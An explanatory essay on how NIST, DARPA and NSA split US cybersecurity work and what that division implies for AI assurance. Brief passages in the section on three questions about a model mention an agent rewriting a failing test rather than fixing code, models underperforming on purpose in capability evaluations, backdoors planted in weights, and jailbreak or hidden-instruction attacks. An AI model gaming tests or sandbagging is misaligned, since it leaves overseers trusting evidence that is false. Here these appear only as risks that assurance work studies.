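# How NIST, DARPA and NSA divide cybersecurity work, and whether the same division suits AI assurance

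## The three agencies and what assurance means

Three US federal agencies divide much of the government's research and standards work on cybersecurity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes public standards and guidelines. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for research that may well fail. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects classified and military systems and publishes security advice, some of it informed by what it learns from breaking into foreign systems. This arrangement is decades old and has a public record, which makes it a natural model for organising AI assurance, which is the work of establishing, on good evidence, whether an AI system has the properties claimed for it. Which features of the cybersecurity arrangement carry over to that work?

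### What the agencies do

Congress founded NIST in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, to replace what NIST (2009) calls a "second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. The agency took its present name in 1988 and belongs to the Department of Commerce. It has no general role in enforcing standards on industry, according to IEEE's *NIST*, a reference page from the engineers' association. Much of what it produces is physical or numerical, such as calibrations, time signals and reference materials. In cybersecurity it mainly produces documents, and it also runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. A bank can adopt, adapt or ignore a NIST guideline unless a contract or some other rule makes it binding. NIST's security guidelines for federal agencies do not cover national security systems, which handle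 classified information or serve military and intelligence functions.

DARPA is a research agency of the Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. The government created it after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and DARPA still gives its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. It has no laboratories of its own. A programme manager picks a problem, sets the goals and pays teams in universities and companies to work on it for a limited number of years. DARPA's *Creating Breakthrough Technologies for National Security*, a fact sheet from the 2015 budget year, describes a small staff of about 210 government employees, half of them programme managers, and some 2,000 contracts, grants and other agreements. The budget has since grown from $2.92 billion to $4.322 billion in fiscal 2026. DARPA also runs open competitions, with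 prizes of up to $10 million. Its programmes usually produce a research result or a prototype showing that something is possible. DARPA leaves it to others, whom it calls transition partners, to turn that into a product people use.

NSA also belongs to the Department of Defense, but it is an intelligence agency too, so its director answers to the secretary of defense and works under the director of national intelligence. Its field is cryptology, which NSA says covers both signals intelligence (intercepting foreign communications) and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity work produces the codes that secure American weapons systems, cryptography for the command of nuclear forces, warnings about what foreign hackers are doing, and advisories on how to keep them out. NSA keeps a public archive of its advisories, though much of what it knows about threats stays classified. NSA's *Mission & Values*,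 an archived page, uses an older name for this work, "information assurance".

Other federal bodies are also involved. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The Office of Management and Budget, in the White House, sets security policy for civilian agencies and can require them to follow a NIST document. The National Science Foundation funds university research and works with DARPA on AI Forge, a programme to make AI more interpretable, controllable and resistant to attack.

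### Grounds for confidence

The word "assurance" came into computing from accountancy, according to the British government's *Introduction to AI assurance*. NIST's glossary entry *Security Assurance* collects half a dozen slightly different official definitions, some of which make assurance a measure of confidence and others the grounds for it. The most useful is the one in NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), where assurance means "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. Assurance therefore requires a definite claim and sufficient evidence for it that is relevant, accurate and credible. People can be confident without such evidence. Online shoppers, for example, trust a long chain of machines they know nothing about, mostly because they have no alternative.

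Security and assurance are therefore different properties. NIST's main catalogue of security controls separates the strength of a protection from the confidence people can place in it. A lock can be excellent even if nobody has examined it. Assurance work also succeeds when careful examination gives good reason to be confident that a lock is bad.

Suppose a small program checks what a user types against a stored password. A tester finds that it accepts the right password and refuses ten thousand wrong ones. This is limited evidence that the program works. With 95 printable characters on the keyboard, there are 95⁸, or about 6.6 quadrillion, possible eight-character passwords, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 210 years. If the programmer left in a secret master password, the tester has almost no chance of finding it. NIST makes the general point that testing can show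 that a program has errors but not that it has none.

In certification, an outsider checks the program against a standard. Suppose a laboratory certifies the program against a standard that requires passwords to have at least eight characters and the program to lock the account after ten wrong guesses. The certificate shows that somebody competent looked for those two features in one version of the program and found them. It does not cover the master password, because the standard has no requirement about master passwords. It also does not cover the version that the programmer ships next month.

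A proof can go further, provided that someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Here one line is enough: for every input *x*, answer yes if and only if *x* equals the stored password. A computer-checked proof that the code meets this specification covers all 6.6 quadrillion cases at once and rules out the master password. But suppose the program compares characters one by one and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with the right first character then takes very slightly longer to fail, and an attacker with a precise enough clock can work out the password one position at a time, in at most 8 × 95 = 760 guesses. The proof remains perfectly valid, since the specification covered the program's answers and left out its timing. (The lockout rule on the certificate would, as it happens, stop this attack after ten guesses.)

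Since each kind of evidence misses different problems, engineers combine them in an assurance case, a written argument that starts from a top-level claim, such as "nobody gets in without the password", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and explicit assumptions to each. NIST ranks such structured reasoning above testing and analysis, and ranks assertion lowest. It counts demonstrations of compliance as assertion, and calls compliance a form of "veneer security" that cannot be the sole basis for trust, even though many organisations work to comply with NIST's own documents. This may be a little hard on certificates, which are worth as much as the examination behind them. The most rigorous work uses formal proof, but it is usually limited to a few critical parts of a system because it is expensive and complex.

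Regulation differs from assurance. A law could require every login program to lock out anyone who keeps guessing passwords, with fines for companies whose programs don't. The law would change what companies have to do, but someone would still have to examine a particular program to get evidence of whether it complies.

### Three questions about an AI model

AI assurance applies the same idea to AI systems. The British government defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Developers and the firms that deploy their models can do this work themselves, but the later *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* gives outside assessors a particularly important role, because who does the checking matters to the public as much as how they do it.

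How much an outside auditor can establish about an AI system depends on access to the company's information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which confirms a specific claim such as how much computing power went into training, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. They define an audit as doing both, with deep access to the company's unpublished information. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the top level the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the best current practice reaches only level one and that levels three and four are not yet feasible.

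The question "Is this model safe?" is too vague to gather evidence about, so it helps to split it into three questions that need different evidence.

*Can the model be attacked?* An attacker may write a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safeguards, hide instructions in a web page that the model will read, or steal the model. This question is the closest of the three to ordinary cybersecurity. One difference is that a proof could permanently rule out a whole class of failures in the login program, whereas NIST has announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails for an AI model is robust against every prompt an adaptive attacker could devise. NIST concludes that developers have to keep monitoring and updating their defences, so evidence on this question is soon out of date.

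*Can the model do dangerous things?* It might break into a power company's network or help an amateur make a pathogen. Unlike a login program, a model may be dangerous even when it works exactly as its makers designed it. Evaluators often measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift is open for public comment until February 2027. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools.

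*Does the model behave as intended?* A programming agent asked to make a failing test pass may rewrite the test instead of fixing the program. No attacker is involved, and the skill is harmless in itself, but this isn't what the user wanted. Intended behavior is hard to specify for a general-purpose assistant. One line was enough for the login program, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what an assistant should do in every conversation it might have.

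A model can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, a weak model may be easy to trick but have no dangerous abilities for an attacker to use. A strong model may resist every known attack and still pursue the wrong goal on its own. The answers also depend on one another. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to perform poorly on purpose. If a model did that during a test of its hacking skills, its failure on the third question would make the evidence on the second unreliable. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at social effects such as addiction to AI, which don't fit neatly under any of the three questions.

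### CAISI and its names

The US government has a unit within NIST that tests the most advanced AI models, and it has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out its new duties and kept it within NIST. The unit's web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a change that followed from President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the rebranding to an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial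 Intelligence". Many of the unit's published assessments still use the name CAISI, which is also the most convenient name for the unit at any date.

Since the latest change of name, the page has listed the same six duties as the 2025 statement, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Guidelines for making AI systems more secure belong to the first question. Tests for capabilities relevant to hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which CAISI conducts under voluntary agreements with developers, belong to the second. The list covers the third much less. The only duty that mentions a model's hidden misbehaviour concerns backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of foreign adversaries, and none of the six expressly covers whether an American model does what its makers and users intend. But CAISI's researchers have not kept strictly to the list, and the unit's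 research blog has a post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents.

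## National security systems and everything else

The security rules for a federal computer system depend more on the type of system than on who owns it. NSA and an interagency committee set the requirements for national security systems, which are roughly those that handle secrets or serve military or intelligence work. All other federal systems must meet NIST's standards. A single department can have systems of both types. The White House and Congress argued for six years about where to draw the line between them, and much of that argument applies again to an AI model that a hospital and an army command both use.

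### How the line came about

Before 1984, the Department of Defense wrote computer security standards mainly for classified information, and the National Bureau of Standards (NIST's name until 1988) wrote them for unclassified information. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, described this division in 1985, when it was already breaking down. In September 1984, President Reagan had signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It covered both classified systems and those holding "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. The directive made the director of NSA "national manager" for the security of all these systems, with authority to review and approve every standard for them. The Bureau could still issue security standards,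 but only with the approval of a steering group under the president's national security adviser.

The case for this was respectable, because NSA had expertise that civilian agencies lacked and a foreign spy can piece together a secret from documents that are each unclassified. Civilian security was also poor. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill of that name, describes a GAO survey of 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies. GAO found every system vulnerable, and only five combined physical, technical and administrative safeguards. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step.

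The definition of "sensitive" was the problem. In October 1986 the administration issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*, which extended the category from national security to other government interests, including economic, agricultural and law-enforcement information. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, told the House committee that he could not think of any data worth spending money on that it excluded. Companies that sold access to databases such as Nexis feared that NSA would restrict what they could offer the public. Representative Jack Brooks complained of NSA's tendency "to classify everything", and Representative Dan Glickman pointed out that a security directive could be issued without the public notice that an ordinary regulation requires. The White House withdrew the policy in March 1987,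 but Directive 145 stayed in force.

Glickman's bill became the U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988). It made the Bureau responsible for standards to protect sensitive information in federal computer systems, but exempted a list of military and intelligence systems and any system always run under the rules for classified information. The Bureau had to draw on NSA's technical guidelines, but only as far as it judged them suitable for civilian agencies. The secretary of commerce could make the standards compulsory. The president could overrule the secretary, but had to do so personally and notify Congress.

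NSA didn't want this, and its director, William Odom, testified that the Bureau would end up duplicating work NSA was already doing. *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, an undated internal CIA memo, says NSA's strategy on one such bill was to delay it in the hope that Congress would run out of time. But Odom had a point about duplication. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that the government would need about 250 more trained civilian staff to evaluate systems and teach other agencies, at about $15 million a year. NIST's own computer security staff stayed far smaller, growing from 17 people in 1988 to fewer than 40 in 1994, according to *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. From 1990, some 30 to 40 per cent of the money for NIST's computer security work came from other agencies, mainly the Department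 of Defense.

An office of that size needed NSA's help, and the terms of that help soon caused trouble. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) reported that the two agencies had signed a memorandum of understanding that March. The memorandum created a working group of three members from each agency to review all new technical methods for protecting sensitive information before NIST made anything public. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there it could go to the president, but NIST could not act on it in the meantime. NIST also agreed to accept NSA's security ratings of computer products without further evaluation.

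Testifying for GAO in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) told a House subcommittee that NSA seemed to have kept "an influence the act was designed to diminish". The act required a president who disliked a finished standard to overrule it publicly, but the memorandum let NSA hold up a project before anyone outside the two agencies had heard of it.

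NSA replied with a serious argument that objecting to a published draft is too late, especially in cryptography, because foreign governments and criminals can read the draft too. NIST and NSA officials also took the fact that no president had ever used the power to overrule a standard as a sign that they worked well together. This is much weaker evidence, since nobody needs a veto if NSA can stop a proposal earlier. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that an arrangement can satisfy both agencies without being what Congress had intended. The agencies sent Congress a letter of clarification in December 1989, but as far as the office knew in 1994, they had never changed the memorandum.

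In July 1990, President George H. W. Bush brought White House policy into line with the act by issuing National Security Directive 42, the *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990), which rescinded nearly all of Directive 145. The new directive kept NSA's director as national manager, but only for national security systems, and denied the director any authority to set policy for other systems. It was not public until 1992, when the White House released part of the text in answer to a freedom of information request.

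In 1994 the staff of the executive branch's Security Policy Board proposed giving defence and intelligence agencies more authority over unclassified systems. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this would run counter to the 1987 act. But Congress kept national security systems as a separate category when it rewrote federal information security law in 2002, and again in the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014*, which contains the definition now in force.

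### The test for a national security system

The definition is in section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the U.S. Code. It has two stages. First, the system must be an information system that a federal agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on an agency's behalf. Second, at least one of these must be true:

- The system's function, operation or use involves intelligence activities.
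- It involves cryptologic activities related to national security.
- It involves command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system.
- It is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, and is not for routine administration such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management.
- Its operators protect it at all times under procedures for information that an executive order or act of Congress keeps classified, in the interest of national defence or foreign policy.

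The exclusion for routine administration applies only to the fifth condition. An ordinary army payroll system therefore falls outside the definition, but one that always runs under classified procedures is a national security system under the sixth condition.

The sixth condition also differs from Directive 42, which covered systems that "contain classified information". It depends on how people run the system rather than on what the system contains. An official who pastes a secret paragraph into an ordinary e-mail has therefore committed a security breach but has not turned the e-mail system into a national security system.

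Most of this is fairly easy to check. An auditor can find out whether a network runs under classified procedures without judging how harmful a leak would be. The word "involves" is vaguer, so people could disagree about a system that only occasionally supports an intelligence agency.

### What changed in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 President Trump replaced Directive 42 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12), the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). NSPM-12 also rescinded a 2022 memorandum by President Biden on the same subject. It keeps the distinction between national security systems and other systems, and adopts the statutory definition of the former. It also adopts two neighbouring provisions that cover other Defense Department and intelligence systems if a breach would have a debilitating effect on those agencies'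 missions.

Under NSPM-12, NIST's cybersecurity standards are the minimum for national security systems unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise. For example, a relevant NIST standard on verifying users' identities applies to a secret military network by default, but the committee can add to it, adapt it or set it aside. This doesn't give NIST any authority over the network, since the standard applies there only because the president has ordered it. For commercial cryptography, the committee's own policy or interim guidance from NSA's director applies instead.

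In 1984 the White House required the Bureau to get approval from a national security group before issuing standards for civilian systems. NIST's standards are now the starting point for national security systems too, but NIST has little say over the exceptions. Directive 42 gave 21 officials a vote on the committee, including the secretary of commerce, whose department includes NIST. NSPM-12 reduces the membership to four (the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence, the budget director and NSA's director), chaired by a member of the National Security Council staff. The secretary of commerce is no longer a member and can only recommend an adviser.

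NSA's director can also issue emergency directives. The grounds include a known or reasonably suspected danger that seriously threatens national security systems, and intelligence that an adversary can attack them and intends to. The director can then tell the head of an agency to take any lawful action in operating such a system, presumably including disconnecting it. For less urgent matters, NSPM-12 moves power from NSA to the committee, which must decide which of NSA's standing orders to keep and reissue those as its own. NSA then withdraws the originals as appropriate.

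### Two cases the line can handle

A civilian agency can run a national security system. The State Department, for example, handles secret diplomatic reports, and any network it always runs under procedures for classified information counts as one. The committee sets the requirements for that network. The Office of Management and Budget, with NSA's help, checks that the department complies, and the head of the department remains accountable for the secrets on the network. The department's public website follows NIST's standards.

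Some systems hold classified information on some days and unclassified information on others. In 1987, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology left these "mixed systems" under the classified rules, provided that their operators follow those rules all the time. The committee wanted to spare operators a second, less strict set of standards for their unclassified work.

A contractor's cloud is a little harder to classify. If a company runs servers for an agency's classified work, they are part of a national security system, because the statute covers contractors who operate systems on an agency's behalf, but the company's servers for a supermarket are not. The company may use the same maintenance software, or even the same staff, for both sets of servers, and the definition doesn't settle how much of what they share is part of the national security system. NSA's emergency directives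 can cover the contractor's system, but they go to the head of the agency, who then has to get the company to act.

The distinction Congress drew more than three decades ago is workable but takes some upkeep, because people in government do not always agree on where a system belongs. NSPM-12 requires every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it yearly. It also gives the committee 60 days to set up a working group to determine which systems at civilian agencies are national security systems.

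### One model with three customers

Suppose a company sells access to the same AI model to a private hospital, a bank and a military command. The hospital uses it to summarise patient records, the bank to look for fraud, and the command to help plan operations.

Under the statutory test, the command's installation is a national security system because it involves command and control of military forces, and it very likely runs under classified procedures too. The other two don't meet the definition's first requirement because they aren't federal systems, and NIST's standards are generally voluntary for them. *Computer Security*, an older Congressional Research Service survey, explains that the government generally does not regulate the security of private systems, though it does require protection for certain information on them, such as financial records. An installation at a Department of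 Veterans Affairs hospital would be a federal system, and NIST's standards would apply to it.

But all three may be running the same weights, the learned numbers that largely determine how the model behaves. The weights alone are not an "information system" that somebody operates for an agency, so it is unclear how the definition applies to them. Yet some of the model's most important security properties depend on its weights. A hidden instruction planted during training may be present in all three copies. If the model is good at breaking into computers, a copy sold to a bank has the same skill. The command can put its copy on an isolated network and vet everyone who uses it, which protects the command's secrets and limits what an attacker can reach, but these precautions don't repair the model.

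Ordinary software raises a version of this problem, since banks and armies often use the same operating system. NIST and NSA dealt with it by evaluating products as well as systems. NSA told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1994 that each agency evaluated some computer security products, that their engineers compared notes to keep the results consistent, and that NSA was helping NIST write criteria for both the civilian and defence sides of the government. An evaluator could likewise examine an AI model once, and each customer's overseers could then examine its own installation. This fits the old arrangement quite well, but the line between national security systems and everything else does not determine who should examine the model, so that has to be decided separately.

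Assigning the whole model to either agency would cause problems. Giving it to NSA as soon as a military command uses it would follow the House committee's treatment of mixed systems, in which the stricter rules cover everything. But a mixed system was one installation under one set of operators, who could follow classified procedures at all times if necessary. A hospital can't do that just to use a popular chatbot. This rule would also give NSA authority over products that millions of civilians use, which is close to what Congress objected to in 1987. Leaving the model to NIST because most of its users are civilians would neglect the military command, the customer for whom a hidden flaw might be most dangerous.

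### Sorting by use or by risk

Another option is to draw the line by use, which has much to recommend it. Mistakes in a patient's summary and in a targeting plan are different kinds of failure, and people who understand one seldom understand the other. A hospital test would have to use medical records and the instructions doctors actually give. Current law already draws the line partly by use, since the statute refers to a system's "function, operation, or use".

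However, the use of a general-purpose model is a poor guide to what else it might do. The hospital's assistant, which writes discharge letters, can also write computer code if somebody asks it to. Finding out how people use a model requires monitoring them, which is a lot to ask of a hospital with confidential records. And if a thief copies the weights, the uses the company approved no longer matter. Sorting by use is therefore least helpful for dangerous capabilities. It is most helpful for the third question about AI assurance, whether the model behaves as intended, because what people intend depends on the job.

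The best argument for drawing the line by risk is that a model's danger doesn't depend only on who uses it. A model that could help someone disable a power grid deserves careful examination even if its only customer is a bank, while a weak model that sorts an army's unclassified mail may need little. Because risk depends partly on the model itself, this approach can also cover the model's weights. Executive Order 14409, under which NSA's director decides which models pass a classified threshold of hacking ability, already draws a line of this kind. The idea is not new. Directive 145 called for protection in proportion to the threat, and the 1987 act required agencies to write security plans "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a breach could cause.

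The history of Directive 145 is the best argument against dividing systems by risk. Its "sensitive" category was based on risk, covering information whose loss could harm the national interest, and within two years officials had stretched it to cover nearly everything the government knew. Even the act's own definition seemed too broad to the engineers' association IEEE, which otherwise supported the bill. GAO warned in February 1987 that the bill did too little to prevent overzealous labelling of systems as sensitive. People can usually find out whether a network runs under classified procedures, but they can argue about risk indefinitely. Risk is especially hard to measure in AI models, because testing can't rule out a dangerous capability.

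It seems best to keep dividing responsibility for installations by type of system, and to use risk to decide how closely to examine the models themselves. The command, unlike the bank, would still answer to the committee and NSA for its classified network. A powerful model would get a thorough examination whoever bought it. Whoever set the risk threshold for that examination would have much the same power as the officials who defined "sensitive" in 1986. In 1987 Congress gave that decision to a civilian agency, with NSA as an adviser, and allowed the president to overrule the result only in public. The same arrangement could work for AI models, except where publishing the threshold would help an attacker. In that case NSA would have a fair argument for secrecy, as it did when it argued that a published draft could not be taken back.

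## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

Most computers in the United States are outside the federal government, so neither NSA's requirements nor NIST's federal ones normally apply to them. NIST publishes the Cybersecurity Framework for the companies, hospitals and town utilities that run these computers. It is a free document that lists what a good security programme should achieve, and using it is voluntary unless another rule or agreement requires it. NIST has written a similar framework for AI, so there is some practical experience of how well this part of the division of work suits that field.

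### Frameworks, catalogues, standards and regulations

NIST publishes several kinds of security documents, though people tend to call them all "standards". Some are much easier to check an organisation against than others. The login program described earlier shows the differences.

A framework lists outcomes without prescribing how to achieve them. One outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework is that an organisation authenticates its users, services and hardware. Passwords, fingerprint readers and smart cards could all help it authenticate users.

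NIST's main catalogue of controls, or specific protections, is Special Publication (SP) 800-53, which lists about 1,000 controls in 20 families. One control limits how many wrong guesses a user can make before the system locks the account, but the catalogue leaves the number blank.

A standard is precise enough that someone can check whether a system meets it. If the standard sets the limit at ten wrong guesses, an examiner can test this by making eleven. NIST's cryptographic standards have to be even more exact, because two machines that encrypt differently can't read each other's messages.

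A regulation is a legal duty that usually carries a penalty. Regulators can enforce a standard fairly easily, and also a control once someone has set the values it leaves blank. A framework is harder to enforce because it leaves so much open. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission, which takes legal action against companies with careless security, said there was really no such thing as complying with the Cybersecurity Framework.

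### How NIST wrote it

In 2011 and 2012 Congress worked on several bills to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, from hackers, but passed none of them. In February 2013 President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which the Congressional Research Service describes as an attempt to deal with the problem without legislation. The order gave NIST a year to produce a framework. According to *Cybersecurity*, the White House's summary of the order, NIST was to work with private companies to identify existing voluntary standards and best practices and build them into one document.

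NIST invited written comments, held five public workshops around the country and published a preliminary version in October 2013. Version 1.0 followed in February 2014. Congress then wrote NIST's role into the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014. The act also barred regulators from using information a company shared with NIST during this work to regulate that company, which made it safer for companies to be frank about their weaknesses.

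The administration thought that some companies already had strong security and wanted the others to catch up. NIST therefore had to collect and organise known methods, which is much quicker than discovering new ones. It published version 1.1 of the framework in 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024. The first version was mainly for critical infrastructure, while version 2.0 is for organisations of any kind.

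### Functions, tiers and profiles

NIST (2024) describes version 2.0 as a taxonomy of high-level outcomes, and does not prescribe how to achieve them. It groups the outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern, which is new in version 2.0, covers who is responsible for security and how much risk the organisation will accept. The other five roughly follow the course of an attack, from knowing what equipment the organisation has and protecting it to noticing an intrusion, dealing with it and getting back to work. NIST now arranges other documents around the same functions, including *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide to managing technology risk.

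The functions divide into 22 categories, and the categories into 106 subcategories, each of which is an outcome with its own code. For example, Protect has a category for identity and access, PR.AA, whose third subcategory, PR.AA-03, covers authentication. NIST also publishes references from the subcategories to the relevant parts of more detailed documents, including SP 800-53. These references matter because the outcomes are general. A company that wants to know how to authenticate its users can follow them from PR.AA-03 to a control.

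An organisation can also place itself in one of four tiers for how it manages risk. At Tier 1 (Partial), people deal with problems as they come up. At Tier 2 (Risk Informed), managers have approved some practices, but the organisation doesn't follow them everywhere. At Tier 3 (Repeatable), people consistently follow formal policies, and at Tier 4 (Adaptive), the organisation keeps improving those policies as it learns. Tier 4 is not necessarily the right goal for a small firm.

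Profiles apply the framework to a particular case. A current profile records which outcomes an organisation achieves now, and a target profile records which it wants to achieve. The difference between them is in effect a list of things to do. Community profiles cover organisations with shared interests, and NIST has written them for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

### A water utility's two profiles

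A hypothetical water utility serves 9,000 people and has twelve employees and an IT contractor who comes in one day a week. Computers control its pumps and chlorine equipment, and the pump supplier can log in to those computers over the internet. The manager and the contractor start with one outcome from each of the framework's functions.

| Outcome | Current profile | Target profile | Work needed |
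|---|---|---|---|
| Govern: people know who is responsible for security | Nobody is | The operations manager is, and reports to the board twice a year | A board decision |
| Identify: the utility has a list of its hardware | A list from 2019, without two pump controllers | A complete list, with a check every quarter | Two days' work |
| Protect: the utility authenticates its users | Staff and the supplier share one password | Everyone has a personal account and needs a code as well as a password | New accounts and a login service |
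| Detect: somebody monitors the network | Nobody reads the logs | The contractor gets an alert about any remote login at night | Monitoring equipment |
| Respond: staff can carry out a plan for incidents | No written plan | A short plan, including how to run the pumps by hand | Writing it and a yearly rehearsal |
| Recover: staff know that the backups work | Nightly backups that nobody has ever tested | An offline copy and two test restorations a year | A disk and an afternoon |

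The utility can't do everything at once, so this month the manager sets up the new accounts and tests the backup, which are cheap and deal with likely problems, and leaves the monitoring equipment for next year's budget. The shared password is a realistic danger. When hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, CISA thought they had probably exploited poor password security and a connection to the internet.

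The utility now has a list of six jobs with costs instead of a vague worry about hackers, but it chose its own target. A less ambitious manager with the same equipment could write a target profile identical to the current one and find no gap. A small gap may therefore mean either good security or low standards. An outsider also has to take the manager's word for the current profile unless somebody checks it.

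### How a voluntary text comes to bind

The framework becomes compulsory when someone with authority over an organisation requires it. In May 2017, for example, President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required the head of each federal agency to use the framework to manage cybersecurity risk.

The framework's effect on private companies depends on their regulator. Under Obama's order, agencies that regulated the security of critical infrastructure had to tell the president whether they had clear authority to set requirements based on the framework, according to *Summary of Final Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2013), a briefing by the law firm Mintz. In energy, the government started with advice. The Department of Energy and energy companies wrote guidance on using the framework, as the department's *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity (EO 13636)* describes. Bank regulators have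 more influence because their examiners visit regularly. In August 2025 the regulators retired their own cybersecurity assessment tool and pointed banks to alternatives, including NIST's framework.

A water utility faces less pressure. Since 2018 federal law has required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, but it doesn't require them to use the framework. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to cover cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Several states and two water associations sued, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October.

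Contracts usually cite something more exact than the Framework. Defence contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet the 110 requirements in another NIST document, SP 800-171. Insurers tend to ask about particular controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy, alleging that the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

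Some states instead reward companies for following the framework. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company that loses personal data in a breach a defence against certain lawsuits if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to one of several recognised documents, including the Cybersecurity Framework. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021. This approach saves the state the cost of employing inspectors. But a judge has to decide, after the breach, what conforming to the framework means, and the Federal Trade Commission says nobody can really comply with it.

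Companies seem well aware that voluntary documents can become binding. On 2 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a revised draft of a profile for semiconductor manufacturers. In response to comments, NIST clarified in the draft that the profile is voluntary and non-regulatory.

### Adoption and effect

The framework is clearly popular, but it is hard to say how many organisations use it. In 2016 Dimensional Research surveyed 338 American IT and security professionals for the security company Tenable. It found that 84 per cent of their organisations used some security framework and 29 per cent used NIST's. About half of respondents saw the investment required as an obstacle to adopting NIST's framework. "Using" the framework can mean anything from one meeting to a year's work, and the respondents did not represent a cross-section of American organisations.

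In February 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the federal agencies responsible for the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had determined how widely organisations used the framework in only three sectors. They had taken first steps in four and done nothing in nine. Some agencies told GAO that the framework's voluntary nature made use hard to determine, and that nobody had developed good measures of improvement.

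GAO's report contains one interesting figure, from the water sector. The EPA gave technical help to 146 water utilities that had asked for it, and found that their use of the controls recommended in the framework rose by about 32 per cent overall. This is evidence that a utility like the imaginary one can act on its list. However, the utilities were volunteers, there was no comparison group, and they had the EPA's help as well as NIST's document. The EPA also measured only the use of controls, so the figure doesn't show whether hackers broke in less often.

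As a result of the 2017 order, the Office of Management and Budget reported in 2018 on the security programmes of 96 federal agencies. It used measures grouped under the framework's functions and rated 71 of the agencies "at risk" or "at high risk". The framework was useful here as a common scale, but the ratings came only a year after the order, so they can't show whether using the framework made agencies safer.

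When the framework was new, the Congressional Research Service thought it was too early to judge the results. More than a decade later, nobody seems to have published a study comparing break-ins at similar organisations that do and don't use it. Such a study would be difficult because organisations that adopt the framework probably care more about security to begin with, many breaches stay secret, and two companies using the framework may have few controls in common.

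The evidence for particular controls is somewhat better. The British government certifies companies that have five basic technical protections under a scheme called Cyber Essentials, and reports that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so the controls probably account for only part of the difference. Still, AI policymakers who want to copy the Cybersecurity Framework would be copying a document that has many users but no measured effect on break-ins.

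### The AI Risk Management Framework

In 2020 Congress directed NIST to write a framework for AI. NIST again worked in public, holding three workshops and taking comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, like the Cybersecurity Framework, and also consists of outcomes divided into functions, categories and subcategories.

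NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities. Map covers what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it might harm. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what to do about the results. Organisations can write current and target profiles, as they can under the Cybersecurity Framework, but the AI framework has no tiers. It also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness, so it covers much more than resistance to attack.

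Suppose the water utility wants an AI system to set its chlorine dose. Under Map, the manager can write down the system's purpose, the people who drink the water and the conditions in which the system will run. This is useful because it may well lead the manager to ask what happens if the system recommends a dangerous dose, and to fit a mechanical limit on the chlorine pump that no software can override and an engineer can test in an hour.

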